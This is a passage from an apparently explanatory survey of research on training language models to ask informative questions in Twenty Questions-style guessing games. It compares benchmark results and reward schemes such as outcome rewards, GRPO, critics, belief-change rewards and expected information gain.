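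The questioner can also give more weight to secrets that it must find quickly. Suppose it loses 3 points per question when the secret is *Oppenheimer* and 2 points per question otherwise. If it chooses its first question evenly at random, it loses 5 points on average when the secret is *Oppenheimer*. If it instead starts with the codes question three times out of four, and with each of the others one time out of eight, that average falls to 3.75 points and is the same for every other secret. In a diagnosis, the extra weight would go to the conditions where delay is most dangerous.

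Worst-case planning is unnecessary if the questioner can divide the secrets in any way it likes. Cui and colleagues prove that splitting the secrets evenly is then the best strategy against an opponent too, at least when the number of secrets is a power of two. But some of these splits require questions that nobody would ask, such as whether the secret is either the first or the third item on a list. Worst-case planning becomes useful when natural questions divide the secrets unevenly.

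The calculation requires building the full tree of possible questions and answers, which took five to six hours for 25 secrets and was infeasible for about 100. Game of Thought therefore searches only a few questions ahead, estimates how good the resulting positions are and solves this smaller game, as strong poker programs do. Cui and colleagues report that its worst-case results were better in every setting they tested than those of plain prompting or an earlier search method that assumed all secrets were equally likely.

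The method needs a complete list of secrets and assumes that the answerer never makes a mistake. It therefore does not help when the model fails to think of the secret, which is a common reason rare secrets go unfound in the open version of the game.

### How well models ask without special training

Two studies from 2026 measured the value of questions asked by models with no special training in the game. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) used the world's 40 most populous cities, or 5.32 bits of entropy, so six perfect questions would always be enough. Each model played 120 games of up to 30 turns. After every answer, another model crossed off the cities that the answer excluded, and the researchers recorded how much the entropy had fallen. In half the tests the questioner could see the remaining cities, and in the other half it knew only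 that the secret was a city.

| Questioner | Success with list | Bits per question with list | Success without list | Bits per question without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0.64 | 81% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 0.42 | 8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 100% | 0.65 | 94% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 0.70 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 100% | 0.78 | 93% | 0.42 |

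The best model needed about seven questions (close to the ideal) when it could see the list of candidates, and about fifteen when it couldn't. Seeing the list roughly doubled the value of most models' questions, which suggests that much of the difficulty is keeping track of which candidates are still possible. BED-LLM's filtered list also helps with this.

Pedrozo and colleagues conclude that reasoning before asking helps, especially without the list. The evidence is strong within the Qwen family, where reasoning raised the success rate from about one game in ten to more than nine in ten. But Llama won 81% of its games without such reasoning, so the very low Qwen scores may reflect a weakness of those models. The study also tested the version of Llama that Tajwar and colleagues had trained on their ten tasks, including *Guess My City*. Without the list, it gained 0.40 bits per question, slightly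 more than ordinary Llama, but won slightly fewer games (78%).

Informative questions did not always lead to a win. When Qwen3-8B played without seeing the list of cities or using reasoning, its questions removed an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits of uncertainty. That left little more than one city on the researchers' hidden list, but the model named the right city in only 8% of games.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning to find questions they considered but didn't ask. Without the list, Qwen3-8B considered nearly ten questions per turn and chose the best one only 19% of the time. The questions it chose gained 0.41 bits on average, while the best ones it considered would have gained 0.94. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers calculated it from the answers the questions would have received, which weren't available to the model when it chose. In the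 games with a list, the best questions Qwen3-30B considered averaged 1.40 bits, more than any yes-or-no question can be expected to yield.

The second study, by Huang and colleagues, tested stronger models, with a limit of twenty turns. When GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, gave the answers, GPT-5 did best, finding 54% of common items (animals, places, foods and so on) and 42% of a separate list of objects. Google's Gemini 3 Flash found 48% and 33%, and gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, found 17% and 11%. When a Qwen model gave the answers instead, GPT-5's results fell to 40% and 34% and Gemini 3 Flash overtook it on common items, so small differences in ranking mean little.

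Wrong answers don't explain why the questioner lost so many games. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's answers in 111 games with those of two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The questioner lost 72% of these games, but GPT-5-mini agreed with the newer models on 99.9% of the 1,669 questions to which both of them gave the same definite yes or no. The check leaves out borderline questions, where answerers are most likely to differ. The newer models served only as judges here, so GPT-5's scores don't show how well they would play.

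Huang and colleagues rated questions with a rescaled form of expected information gain, so their scores are not in bits. They first compared the measure with the judgement of a person who chose the better of two questions without seeing the scores, and the two agreed on 76.5% of 200 pairs. Models that asked more informative questions generally won more often, but there were clear exceptions. On common items, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had almost the same question scores (0.205 and 0.203), but their success rates were 54% and 42%.

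Part of the explanation is that some models make better use of the answers. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished conversation and asked for a guess, stronger models named the secret more often. The 2023 swap experiment by Zhang and colleagues had suggested the same. Most models' first questions removed much of the uncertainty, but their later ones often failed to separate the few similar candidates that remained.

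Models also misjudge how much they still need to ask. Huang and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles, knowing exactly which facts each one lacked. When a puzzle lacked two facts, models underestimated the number missing more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When models had to decide for themselves how many facts to ask for, none picked the right pair more than 40% of the time. A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking. Most models gathered enough information almost as often when only their second question asked for a missing fact as when their first one did.

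## Rewarding the final guess

The simplest way to train a questioner is to have a program check whether the model named the secret and score the whole game accordingly. This score is an outcome reward, and designers often subtract a small penalty for each question. Unlike expected information gain, which can rank individual questions, an outcome reward doesn't require a list of candidates or a probability for every possible answer.

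### Charging for each question

In LMRL Gym's version of Twenty Questions, the questioner loses one point for every turn that fails to name the secret and none for the turn that names it, according to *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024). A correct guess on the first turn scores 0, a win on the tenth turn scores −9 and a lost game scores −20. The recorded games in LMRL Gym's collection averaged −17.3.

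Under this rule, speed counts for more than winning. A win on the twentieth turn scores −19, only one point better than a loss, while winning on the sixth turn instead of the twelfth is worth six points. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 scoring gave more weight to winning, and a win on the last turn still earned 70% of what a fast one did. Auzina and colleagues also put most of the weight on winning. In their game, a win earns 2 points and each turn subtracts 0.05, so twenty turns take away half of what a win earns. A repeated question loses one point and an invalid one loses five. Of these penalties, the small one for each turn raised the success rate most during training.

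A penalty per question also encourages early guessing, because a wrong guess is penalized no more than a question. Suppose three equally likely animals remain in LMRL Gym's version. If the model names them one after another, it loses 0, 1 or 2 points, an average of 1. If it first asks a question that separates one animal from the other two, it loses 1, 1 or 2 points, an average of 1.33. Asking becomes the better choice only when at least five equally likely candidates remain. For an assistant, the consequences of a wrong guess depend on the task. A wrong sketch may waste a few seconds of the user's time, but a wrong flight booking is far worse than another question.

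### How GRPO uses the scores

Many recent projects train the questioner with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics problems. The model plays a group of G games for the same secret, choosing its words with some randomness so that the games differ. The program then computes an advantage for each game, which measures how much better or worse it went than the others:

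$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here Rᵢ is the score of game i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Training raises the probability of everything the questioner wrote in games with a positive advantage and lowers it in games with a negative advantage. Each game is compared only with other games that have the same secret, so a win at "dog" doesn't count for more than a win at "honeycrisp" just because "dog" is easier to guess.

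If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and the model plays sixteen games per secret, the advantages are as follows:

| Wins in the group | Advantage of each win | Advantage of each loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare win has a large effect, while the fifteenth win in a group of sixteen has almost none.

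GRPO also limits how far the model can move on the basis of one batch of games. Let ρ be the probability of a word under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that played the game. For each word, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. Auzina and colleagues set the range from 0.8 to 1.28. Once an update has made a word from a good game 28% more probable, raising it further brings no benefit. They left out another common safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because it made no noticeable difference.

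### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns from differences between games, so a group in which every game gets the same score contributes nothing. If the model wins 10% of its games and plays sixteen per secret, the chance that a group contains no win is

$$0.9^{16} \approx 0.185$$

so about 19% of the groups give no information about how to win. At a success rate of 1%, the share is 85%, and for a model that never wins it is 100%.

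The 19% figure is based on all secrets being equally hard, so it is optimistic for most real lists. After imitation training, Auzina and colleagues' smaller model won 9.97% of its games on the test words. If those words had been equally hard, the model would have found 57% of them with eight attempts at each, but it found only 32%. Its wins came from a minority of the words, so random words would have produced many more groups without a win than the formula gives. This is a good reason to train on words of medium difficulty, as the researchers did.

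Penalizing each question doesn't help under LMRL Gym's rule when the model loses all sixteen games, because every lost game scores −20. With the penalties that Auzina and colleagues use, lost games can have different scores, so the model can at least learn not to repeat itself. A penalty per question is more useful when the model wins all sixteen games, because faster wins still score higher than slower ones and the model can keep learning to ask fewer questions.

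Before supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, played more than 3,000 games, eight for each test word, and won none. After learning to imitate example games, it won 9.97% of its games. The same training raised the win rate of the 4-billion-parameter version from 5.02% to 13.34%.

For the examples, Auzina and colleagues kept Gemini 2.0 Flash's fastest win for each of 341 words, including ties, which gave 562 games. They then split the games into single turns and trained the model to write the next question given everything before it. This worked better than training on complete conversations.

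A strong enough model can skip the imitation stage if the game is easy. Zhou and colleagues began most of their training with imitation, but Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, won often enough without it when the list contained only ten words.

### Good questions in lost games

When the model wins, GRPO gives every question in the game the same positive advantage. In the honeycrisp game, training on the outcome alone would have made the pointless questions about bananas and pineapples more probable, along with the useful question that narrowed the secret to an apple, a pear or an orange. If the model had run out of turns one guess earlier, training would have made all of these questions less probable.

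Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve the reward. Abdulhai and colleagues illustrate it with a car seller who mentions an attractive feature several turns before the customer agrees to buy. The training method has to identify the remark that led to the sale, even though the reward arrives only at the end.

Averaging over many games favours better questions, but slowly. Suppose a good opening question raises the chance of winning from 10% to 20%, and half the games in a large group begin with it. The model still loses four in five of those games, and each loss makes the model less likely to ask that question again. Each loss has an advantage of −0.42 and each win +2.38, so the good opening has an average advantage of about +0.14. Advantages within a group are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, about seven times that average, so the model needs many games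 before the difference shows clearly.

### Predicting the score during the game

Zhou and colleagues addressed the credit problem in 2024 by training additional models, known as critics, to predict how the rest of the game would go. One prediction, V(s), is the score the questioner can expect from position s, before it has chosen its next question. The other, Q(s, a), is the score it can expect after asking question a. The difference is the advantage of that question:

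$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

If the model would lose 14 more points on average from the current position but only 12 after asking whether the secret is a fruit, the question has an advantage of +2, even if the model later wastes its turns and loses.

The critics learn from pairs of neighbouring positions. The prediction after a question should equal the points gained or lost on that turn, r, plus the predicted score from the next position, s′:

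$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma V(s')$$

The discount γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later points a little less weight. At the end of a game, training can compare the critics' predictions with the real result, and repeated updates spread that information back to earlier turns. The questioner's training then uses each question's advantage as the reward for the words in that question.

The critics can learn from old games, so training requires less new play. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method at the time, discards its games after each update. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples of play to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Zhou and colleagues therefore report at least a hundredfold improvement in efficiency. But −17 is a low score, barely better than the average of the games recorded for LMRL Gym, and the comparison used a list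 of only 157 words.

A critic can also be badly wrong about questions it has never seen. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on recorded games, their best version scored −14.1, compared with −15.4 for imitating the most successful games and −16.8 for imitating all of them. A version that followed the critic's predictions without staying close to the recorded questions scored −20, the score for losing every game. The researchers warn that a critic trained this way often overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions because there are no new games to correct it.

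Abdulhai and colleagues had already found that predicted scores could help. On their scale, the average recorded game scored 50 and the best possible score was 100. Two methods that learned to predict scores from recorded games reached 87.1 and 82.9 on Twenty Questions, compared with 77.1 for imitating the best games and 72.9 for PPO.

The drawback is having to train an extra model. Zhou and colleagues mostly trained a questioner with about 100 million parameters, so adding critics was practical. Auzina and colleagues think a separate critic for a large language model requires too much computing power in many cases. GRPO doesn't need one because it compares each game with the others in its group.

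### Learning from pairs of games

Tajwar and colleagues' PAPRIKA also uses recorded games, but compares them directly instead of predicting scores. The model plays twenty games for each secret. The program pairs a successful game with a slower or failed one, and training makes the questions in the better game more probable relative to those in the worse one. The model can learn to finish sooner from a pair of wins, and can learn which questions lead to a correct guess when a win is paired with a loss.

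This makes good use of rare wins, because a single win is enough to form a pair. At a success rate of 10%, twenty attempts produce at least one win for about 88% of secrets, again assuming they are equally hard. The credit problem remains, because the faster game may contain poor questions and the slower one good ones. Choosing the fastest win filters out some useless questions, since a game with several of them is unlikely to be the fastest.

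### What whole-game GRPO achieves

StarPO, a 2025 method, applies GRPO to complete multi-turn games and gives every question in a game the same advantage. Auzina and colleagues compared it with their own method, which adds a reward for each question. The table shows the results on their test words. Pass@8 is the share of secrets that the model found in at least one of eight attempts.

| Model | Success rate | Pass@8 |
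|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B after imitation | 9.97% | 32.03% |
| Qwen3-1.7B after StarPO | 16.54% | 45.73% |
| Qwen3-4B after imitation | 13.34% | 36.87% |
| Qwen3-4B after StarPO | 24.36% | 59.12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no game training | 14.35% | 47.34% |
| Qwen3-235B, no game training | 8.83% | 27.71% |

Rewarding only complete games works despite the credit problem. StarPO raised both models' success rates by more than half, and even the smaller model won slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.2, which has hundreds of times as many parameters. Auzina and colleagues cite their own model's lead over DeepSeek as support for specialised training, but the StarPO result shows that a model can gain such a lead without rewards for individual questions.

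Details of the method changed the results by several points. With the smaller model, averaging over the words in each game and then over games gave 16.54%, while pooling the words from all games gave 12.24% at the same learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update). This may be partly because pooling gives longer games more weight, and lost games always run to the last turn. The larger model also did best with per-game averaging, but at a lower learning rate pooling did better, 21.07% against 20.21%.

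### Limiting what the model asks of the user

A questioner can often raise its success rate by trying more answers and letting the other player correct it. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*. The Pareto frontier in the title is the set of best available compromises between solving the task and troubling the user, so pushing it forward means solving more tasks for the same amount of trouble.

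The three games come from UserRL, an earlier benchmark and training method. In *Telepathy-Gym*, the model must identify a secret entity from yes-or-no answers. *Turtle-Gym* uses lateral-thinking puzzles known as turtle soup, and in *Function-Gym* the model tests numbers to work out a hidden formula. In each game, the model can ask for information or submit an answer and learn whether it is right. Only submitted answers count as a burden on the user.

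The obvious way to reduce the number of submissions is to subtract a penalty for each one. If R is the task score, U the number of submissions and w the size of the penalty, training maximises the average of R − wU. Yao and colleagues tried three values of w, and none improved the trade-off between success rate and number of submissions. The penalty could reduce submissions, but it could also lower the success rate by discouraging exploration. They attribute this to the sparse reward, which gives the model too little feedback on how to gather information efficiently.

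An alternative, Behavioral Agentic Optimization (BAO), trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model imitates example games written by GPT-4o that show useful habits, such as keeping a list of hypotheses, revising it after a surprising answer and tracking how many turns remain. In the second, it trains with GRPO and receives a small penalty, 0.002 in the main experiments, whenever it submits two answers in a row without seeking information between them. Another penalty applies when it fails after using up its text allowance on reasoning before the turns run out.

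BAO also varies the credit within a game. Each turn receives the rewards that come after it, reduced by 20% for each turn of delay. A question asked ten turns before a win receives only about a tenth as much credit as the winning turn.

The table gives the results for the guessing game. The last column shows the share of turns on which the model submitted an answer.

| Method and model size | Right on first answer | Right within two answers | Right by the end | Turns used for answers |
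|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL, 1.7B | 27% | 27% | 44% | 65% |
| BAO, 1.7B | 56% | 59% | 61% | 16% |
| UserRL, 4B | 49% | 51% | 66% | 43% |
| BAO, 4B | 51% | 66% | 66% | 19% |
| BAO without the example habits, 4B | 49% | 54% | 56% | 15% |
| BAO without the penalties, 4B | 39% | 44% | 56% | 53% |

The smaller model improved on every measure. The larger model found no more secrets by the end than its UserRL counterpart, but it needed fewer submissions to find them. Nearly all the published success rates for this game are multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the test had only 41 secrets. The difference between 49% and 51% would then be one game. Gemini 3 Flash, without this training, was right on its first answer 80% of the time.

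Yao and colleagues plot the full trade-off curve, success rate against the number of permitted submissions, only for *Function-Gym*. BAO's curve lies above UserRL's. With the larger model, the main results give success rates of 27% for BAO and 24% for UserRL with one submission, 54% and 41% with two, and 69% and 53% by the end of the game. The penalties did lower BAO's success rate on this task. Without them, the model was right on its first answer 33% of the time and by the end 72% of the time, but it used 38% of its turns for submissions instead of 21%.

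These figures are a poor measure of how much trouble the model's questions cause the user. Yao and colleagues count clarifying questions as interactions with the environment, even in the guessing game, where a simulated player answers them. Since they measure the user's involvement as a share of all turns, a model can lower that share by asking more questions before it answers, even though a real assistant's user would have to answer those questions too.

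## Rewarding each question

One way to avoid the credit problem is to score each question separately. Expected information gain can serve as the score because a program can estimate it without knowing how the game will end.

### Learning from ranked pairs of questions

In an early attempt, *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) used information gain to choose training examples for Llama 2-Chat 7B, an open model from Meta. The model trained on a small version of the game, in which the questioner saw eight candidates, four from each of two categories such as birds and weapons.

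The same model wrote a question and then answered it for each of the eight candidates. If four answers were yes and four were no, the question was worth 1 bit. Otherwise the model wrote more questions until one split the list evenly. The program added that question and its answer to the game and repeated the process from the new position. From 10,000 games, the researchers collected 55,000 pairs, each containing a question worth 1 bit and another worth less than 0.8 bits.

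They trained the model on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better question in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. For comparison, they trained another version to imitate only the perfect questions.

| Test list | Success before training | After imitation | After DPO | Questions per win before training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 new items from familiar categories | 57% | 47% | 69% | 7.1 | 5.2 |
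| 8 things from new categories | 51% | 42% | 61% | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 8 celebrities | 71% | 47% | 72% | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 new items from familiar categories | 44% | – | 51% | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 29 varied concepts | 17% | – | 31% | 8.8 | 8.1 |

Training the model to imitate perfect questions shortened the games it won, but it won fewer games. DPO may have worked better because it also shows the model which questions to avoid. Much of the improvement was in the questions the model asked after a negative answer. If the answer to "Is it a bird?" was no, the untrained model tended to ask a poor question next, while the trained model asked about the other category.

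The results are less convincing further from the training data. On celebrities, the success rate barely changed. On the list of 29 concepts, the percentages correspond to nine wins instead of five. But the average information gain per question fell slightly there, from 0.31 to 0.28 bits, so better questions don't obviously explain the extra wins.

Hartmann and colleagues point out another weakness of the pairs, which is that they come from the untrained model and so become outdated as training changes the questions the model asks. Three methods from 2026 avoid this by scoring new questions throughout training.

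### Rewarding a rise in the model's belief

Auzina and colleagues published ΔBelief-RL in February 2026. It relies on the fact that the training program knows the secret. After every answer, the program adds the words "Is the secret" to the transcript and reads off the probability that the model would continue with the right word. This probability is the model's belief in the secret, b. The score of a question is the change in its logarithm:

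$$\Delta\text{Belief}_t = \log \frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}}$$

If the secret is "honeycrisp" and the model raises the probability it gives "honeycrisp" from 0.001 to 0.01 on learning that the secret is a fruit, the question earns credit even if the model later loses the game. The program only has to read that probability, so nobody has to train a critic to predict the score, and the model doesn't have to write anything extra.

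The researchers checked this measure in two ways before training on it. First, they had Qwen3 models read games that DeepSeek-V3.2 had played, and found that the models' belief in the secret generally rose during a game, and rose more in games that DeepSeek won. Second, they had models write eight questions at every turn, obtained the answer to each and kept the question that raised the belief most. This increased success rates for all three model sizes. The method can't be used in a real game, because choosing the question requires knowing the secret, but the result suggests that a model trained to raise the belief would also win more often.

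During training, the reward for turn t combines the result of the game, the belief change and the penalties for slow, repeated or invalid questions:

$$r_t = r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \max(\Delta\text{Belief}_t,\, 0) + r_{\text{penalty}}$$

The weight λ is 0.1. The "max" clips the belief change at zero, so a question that lowers the belief costs nothing.

GRPO normally compares whole games, but here it compares turns. The fifth question of one game, for example, is scored against the fifth questions of the other games with the same secret. This gives each question its own advantage, but the comparison is rough. By the fifth turn, the player may have narrowed the secret to fruit in one game and still be asking whether the secret is alive in another, and a question can gain more in some positions than in others.

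| Model and training | Success rate | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, outcome reward only (StarPO) | 16.54% | 45.73% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ΔBelief-RL | 24.80% | 53.10% |
| Qwen3-4B, outcome reward only (StarPO) | 24.36% | 59.12% |
| Qwen3-4B, ΔBelief-RL | 33.72% | 63.97% |

For the larger model, the paper's appendix repeats the higher success rate of 35.65% from the test with other answerers and gives a pass@8 of 66.05%. With either set of figures, rewarding individual questions improved on the outcome reward by at least nine points.

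The trained models also stopped repeating themselves sooner than those trained with StarPO, and their games became shorter. When Auzina and colleagues allowed fifty turns instead of twenty, the larger model's lead over StarPO grew to 26 points, so it was still using new answers well beyond the length of its training games.

It is less clear that the models improved for the intended reason. The larger model's belief in the secret rose faster over a game after training. The smaller model's belief rose at about the same rate as before, although its success rate had more than doubled since the imitation stage. Some of that gain may have come from repeating fewer questions.

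Training went well with a weight of 0.05 on belief change and best at 0.1, but collapsed at 0.5 and above. The raw belief changes ranged from about −22 to 24, so at a weight of 0.1 a single question could earn as much as 2.4 points, more than the 2 points for winning. At 0.5 it could earn 12, and the result of the game would barely affect the total reward.

### Why belief change and information gain agree on average

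Belief change measures how much one answer changed the probability of one secret, whereas expected information gain is an average over all possible secrets. If the questioner's beliefs are correct, the average belief change equals the expected information gain.

With the eight equally likely animals, for example, the answer to "Is it a mammal?" always doubles the probability of the true animal. The answer to "Is it a dog?" raises that probability from 1/8 to 1 if the secret is the dog, but only to 1/7 if it is any other animal.

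| Question | Belief change if the secret is the dog | If it is another animal | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it a mammal?" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "Is it a dog?" | 3 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.54 bits |

The averages are the expected information gains of the two questions. In general, if secret i has probability pᵢ before the question and pᵢ(a) after answer a, then

$$\sum_i p_i \sum_a P(a \mid i)\,\log_2 \frac{p_i(a)}{p_i} = \mathrm{EIG}(q)$$

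The two rewards therefore differ in variance. The dog question is worth about half a bit on average, but in any single game it earns either 3 bits or almost nothing. GRPO makes this more noticeable because all the games in a group have the same secret. In a group where the secret is the dog, guessing the dog looks like an excellent opening, and training makes it more probable. Groups with the other seven animals make it less probable, so the model needs many secrets to learn that it is a weak opening. A reward equal to the expected gain would favour the mammal question in every group.

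The other difference is whose beliefs the reward depends on. The equality holds only if each secret occurs as often as the questioner expects. Suppose the questioner considers all eight animals equally likely, but the training program always picks a mammal. "Is it a mammal?" still doubles the probability the questioner gives the secret and earns 1 bit, although someone who knew how the program chose would learn nothing from the answer. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) work out the general case in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*. When the questioner's expectations are wrong, the average belief change equals the gain for a correctly informed questioner plus an amount that grows as the actual questioner's predictions of the answers get worse.

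A language model's beliefs are not correct in this sense. The model may give a common word such as "dog" a high probability before it has any evidence, or raise a word's probability simply because a related word has just appeared. Hartmann and colleagues prefer information gain for this reason, arguing that a change in one probability may not reflect a real gain in information.

### What clipping changes

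Without clipping, the belief changes in a game add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final belief to the starting belief, regardless of the beliefs in between. If the belief in the secret goes from 0.1 to 0.2, back to 0.1 and up to 0.2 again, the changes are +1, −1 and +1 bits. The total is 1 bit, the same as if the belief had doubled once.

With clipping, the fall counts as zero, so the total is 2 bits, twice what the model would earn without clipping for reaching the same final belief. It could in principle earn more by asking questions that make its belief rise and fall.

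The penalty for each turn limits the gain from this. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in training software, doubling the belief adds 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.07 points, while two extra turns subtract 0.1. A fall and recovery therefore produces a net gain only if the belief changes by a factor of more than about 2.7. Changes of that size occur, given the range that the researchers report.

Clipping also inflates the reward for questions whose answers may be wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong, the mammal question raises the belief in the secret by 0.85 bits after a correct answer and lowers it by 2.32 bits after a wrong one. The average is 0.53 bits, which is the information gain. Clipping sets the loss to zero, which raises the average to 0.76 bits. The average for the dog question rises from 0.25 to 0.38 bits, so the mammal question, which is the better one, still gets about twice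 the reward.

The ranking can be wrong when irrelevant text changes the model's beliefs. Suppose a useless question doubles the probability the model assigns to the secret half the time and halves it the other half. The question's average reward should be zero, but clipping negative rewards to zero raises it to 0.5 bits, nearly as much as naming one of the eight animals earns when the answers are reliable.

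Clipping worked better in practice than the alternatives Auzina and colleagues tried. Training was noticeably worse when they left the belief changes as they were, squeezed them into a fixed range, or adjusted them with a slower-moving copy of the model. The unclipped version produced very large negative scores that outweighed the result of the game. Keeping only the increases but rescaling them worked almost as well as simple clipping. Clipping gives up some accuracy, but the gain in stability apparently mattered more.

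### Rewarding expected information

ASIG, which Hartmann and colleagues presented in July 2026, rewards the model directly for each question's expected information gain, using the same estimate that BED-LLM uses during play. The model being trained supplies both the fifteen candidates and the answer probabilities for each one. The estimate lies between 0 and 1 bit.

The information reward covers only the first question of each three-turn stretch of play. An outcome reward covers all three turns, with 5 points for naming the secret and −1 for every other turn. Later turns count for 10% less each, and the total is divided by the sum of the weights:

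$$R = \mathrm{EIG}(q_1) + \frac{r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 + 0.81\,r_3}{2.71}$$

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the outcome scores of the three turns. The outcome part is about 0.79 if the model finds the secret on the third turn and −1 if it doesn't find it at all. This difference of about 1.79 points is larger than the 1-point difference between a useless question and a perfect one, so late in a game ASIG largely rewards guessing correctly. Early in a game, three turns are hardly ever enough to find the secret, so the outcome part is nearly always −1 and which question scores best depends on the information gain.

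The researchers switched off the information reward for the first 20 of the 40 training rounds. The untrained models rarely made specific guesses, and the researchers wanted to teach them to guess before rewarding their other questions.

| Model and list | Before training | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
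| Qwen2.5-14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

ASIG more than doubled the smaller model's success rate on both lists. The larger model's gains were small, about the size of the variation between repetitions.

In one published pair of games, the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model had to identify a fir before and after training. Before training, it asked about sunlight, thorns and whether the plant had a distinctive smell when crushed. It didn't ask about conifers until its fifteenth question, and it asked about a maple tree on its last turn. After training, it asked about conifers on its ninth question, later tried pine, cedar and spruce, and named the fir on its sixteenth. Across all games, the smaller model made specific guesses earlier and much more often after training, while the larger model guessed about as often as before.

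ASIG saves time during play but requires extra work in training, where every question needs its own list of candidates and a set of estimated answers.

The estimate also has a weakness that belief change doesn't: it doesn't depend on the true secret. If the secret is a fir and the model's list contains only garden flowers, a question that divides the flowers evenly still gets a reward of one full bit. ΔBelief-RL would reward that question only if the answer raised the model's probability for a fir.

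### Letting another model estimate the gain

In October 2026, Kriz and colleagues introduced AR-BED (Amortized Reasoning for Bayesian Experimental Design), which takes the estimate out of the trained model's hands. Before training begins, the researchers fix a list of 200 animals and treat them as equally likely. A separate and much stronger model, GPT-5, then estimates the probability of each answer (yes, no or maybe) for every animal on the list. The program updates the probability of each animal after every answer, exactly as in the example with eight animals, and computes the expected information gain of the next question:

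$$r = \sum_i p_i \sum_a P(a \mid i)\,\big[\log P(a \mid i) - \log P(a)\big]$$

This formula doesn't use the trained model's own beliefs, so they can't distort the reward or shift it during training. With AR-BED, the same question in the same position always has the same value. When the model estimates its own gains, each update changes both the questions it asks and the standard used to score them.

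AR-BED also trains the reasoning that the model writes before each question. GRPO applies the question's advantage to the whole output, so thoughts that lead to informative questions become more probable along with the questions. AR-BED uses no outcome reward.

When training rewards one question at a time, the model doesn't have to play complete games. GPT-5 played 250 games with 100 of the animals as secrets, and the researchers took 1,200 positions from those games. For each position, the model being trained, Google's small open model Gemma-4-E4B, wrote eight alternative questions, and the program scored each one.

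The trained model found 43% of the animals in the test, 41% of the plants and 17% of the celebrities. The test animals had not been secret answers during training, but they were on the list of 200 that determined the rewards. Success on plants and celebrities is therefore better evidence that the model learned to ask good questions in general.

Kriz and colleagues compared this model with versions that lacked either the training or the reasoning. Having the untrained model reason before asking lowered its success rate in all four categories tested. Training the model without reasoning raised its success rate for animals, celebrities and countries but lowered it for plants. The model trained with reasoning had the highest success rate in every category.

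The harm from untrained reasoning is surprising, since Pedrozo and colleagues found that reasoning helped Qwen models a lot in their city game. Length may explain part of the harm. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens per turn, and a game that ended with an invalid question counted as a loss, so a model that reasoned for too long could lose without having asked a bad question. Training used a tighter limit of 512 tokens, so some of AR-BED's gain may come from learning to reason briefly.

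The researchers also compared the two kinds of reward directly. In one version, the model received the expected gain of its question as its reward. In the other, it received the gain that the actual answer produced for the actual secret, which is an unclipped belief change calculated with the external model's beliefs.

| Reward | Bits per question, animals | Success, animals | Success, celebrities |
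|---|---|---|---|
| Actual gain | 0.42 | 34.0% | 23.3% |
| Expected gain | 0.48 | 43.3% | 17.3% |

The expected gain also worked better on plants and countries. This fits the argument about variance, but celebrities are an exception, and each row comes from a single trained model that played 150 games per category. The two gains also differed in more than variance. Only half the animals on the list were used as secrets in training, so the actual gain included the extra amount that comes from wrong expectations. The result also does not show that AR-BED's reward would beat ΔBelief-RL, which uses the model's own beliefs, clips them and adds an outcome reward.

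AR-BED runs quickly. One game took 39 seconds, while BED-LLM took 2,376 seconds, about 61 times as long. A training step took 47 seconds, compared with 136 for a version of ASIG, partly because the program can store and reuse GPT-5's estimates. These figures cover only time, not the price of the calls to GPT-5.

### Why two groups disagree about ASIG

Kriz and colleagues reran ASIG as a comparison and found that, without reasoning, it did no better than the untrained model. Hartmann and colleagues had reported that ASIG more than doubled the success rate of their smaller model, also without reasoning.

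Both findings can be true, because the two groups used different rewards and models. Kriz and colleagues tested only half of ASIG's reward, removing the outcome reward to isolate the effect of information gain. They also used Gemma instead of Qwen2.5.

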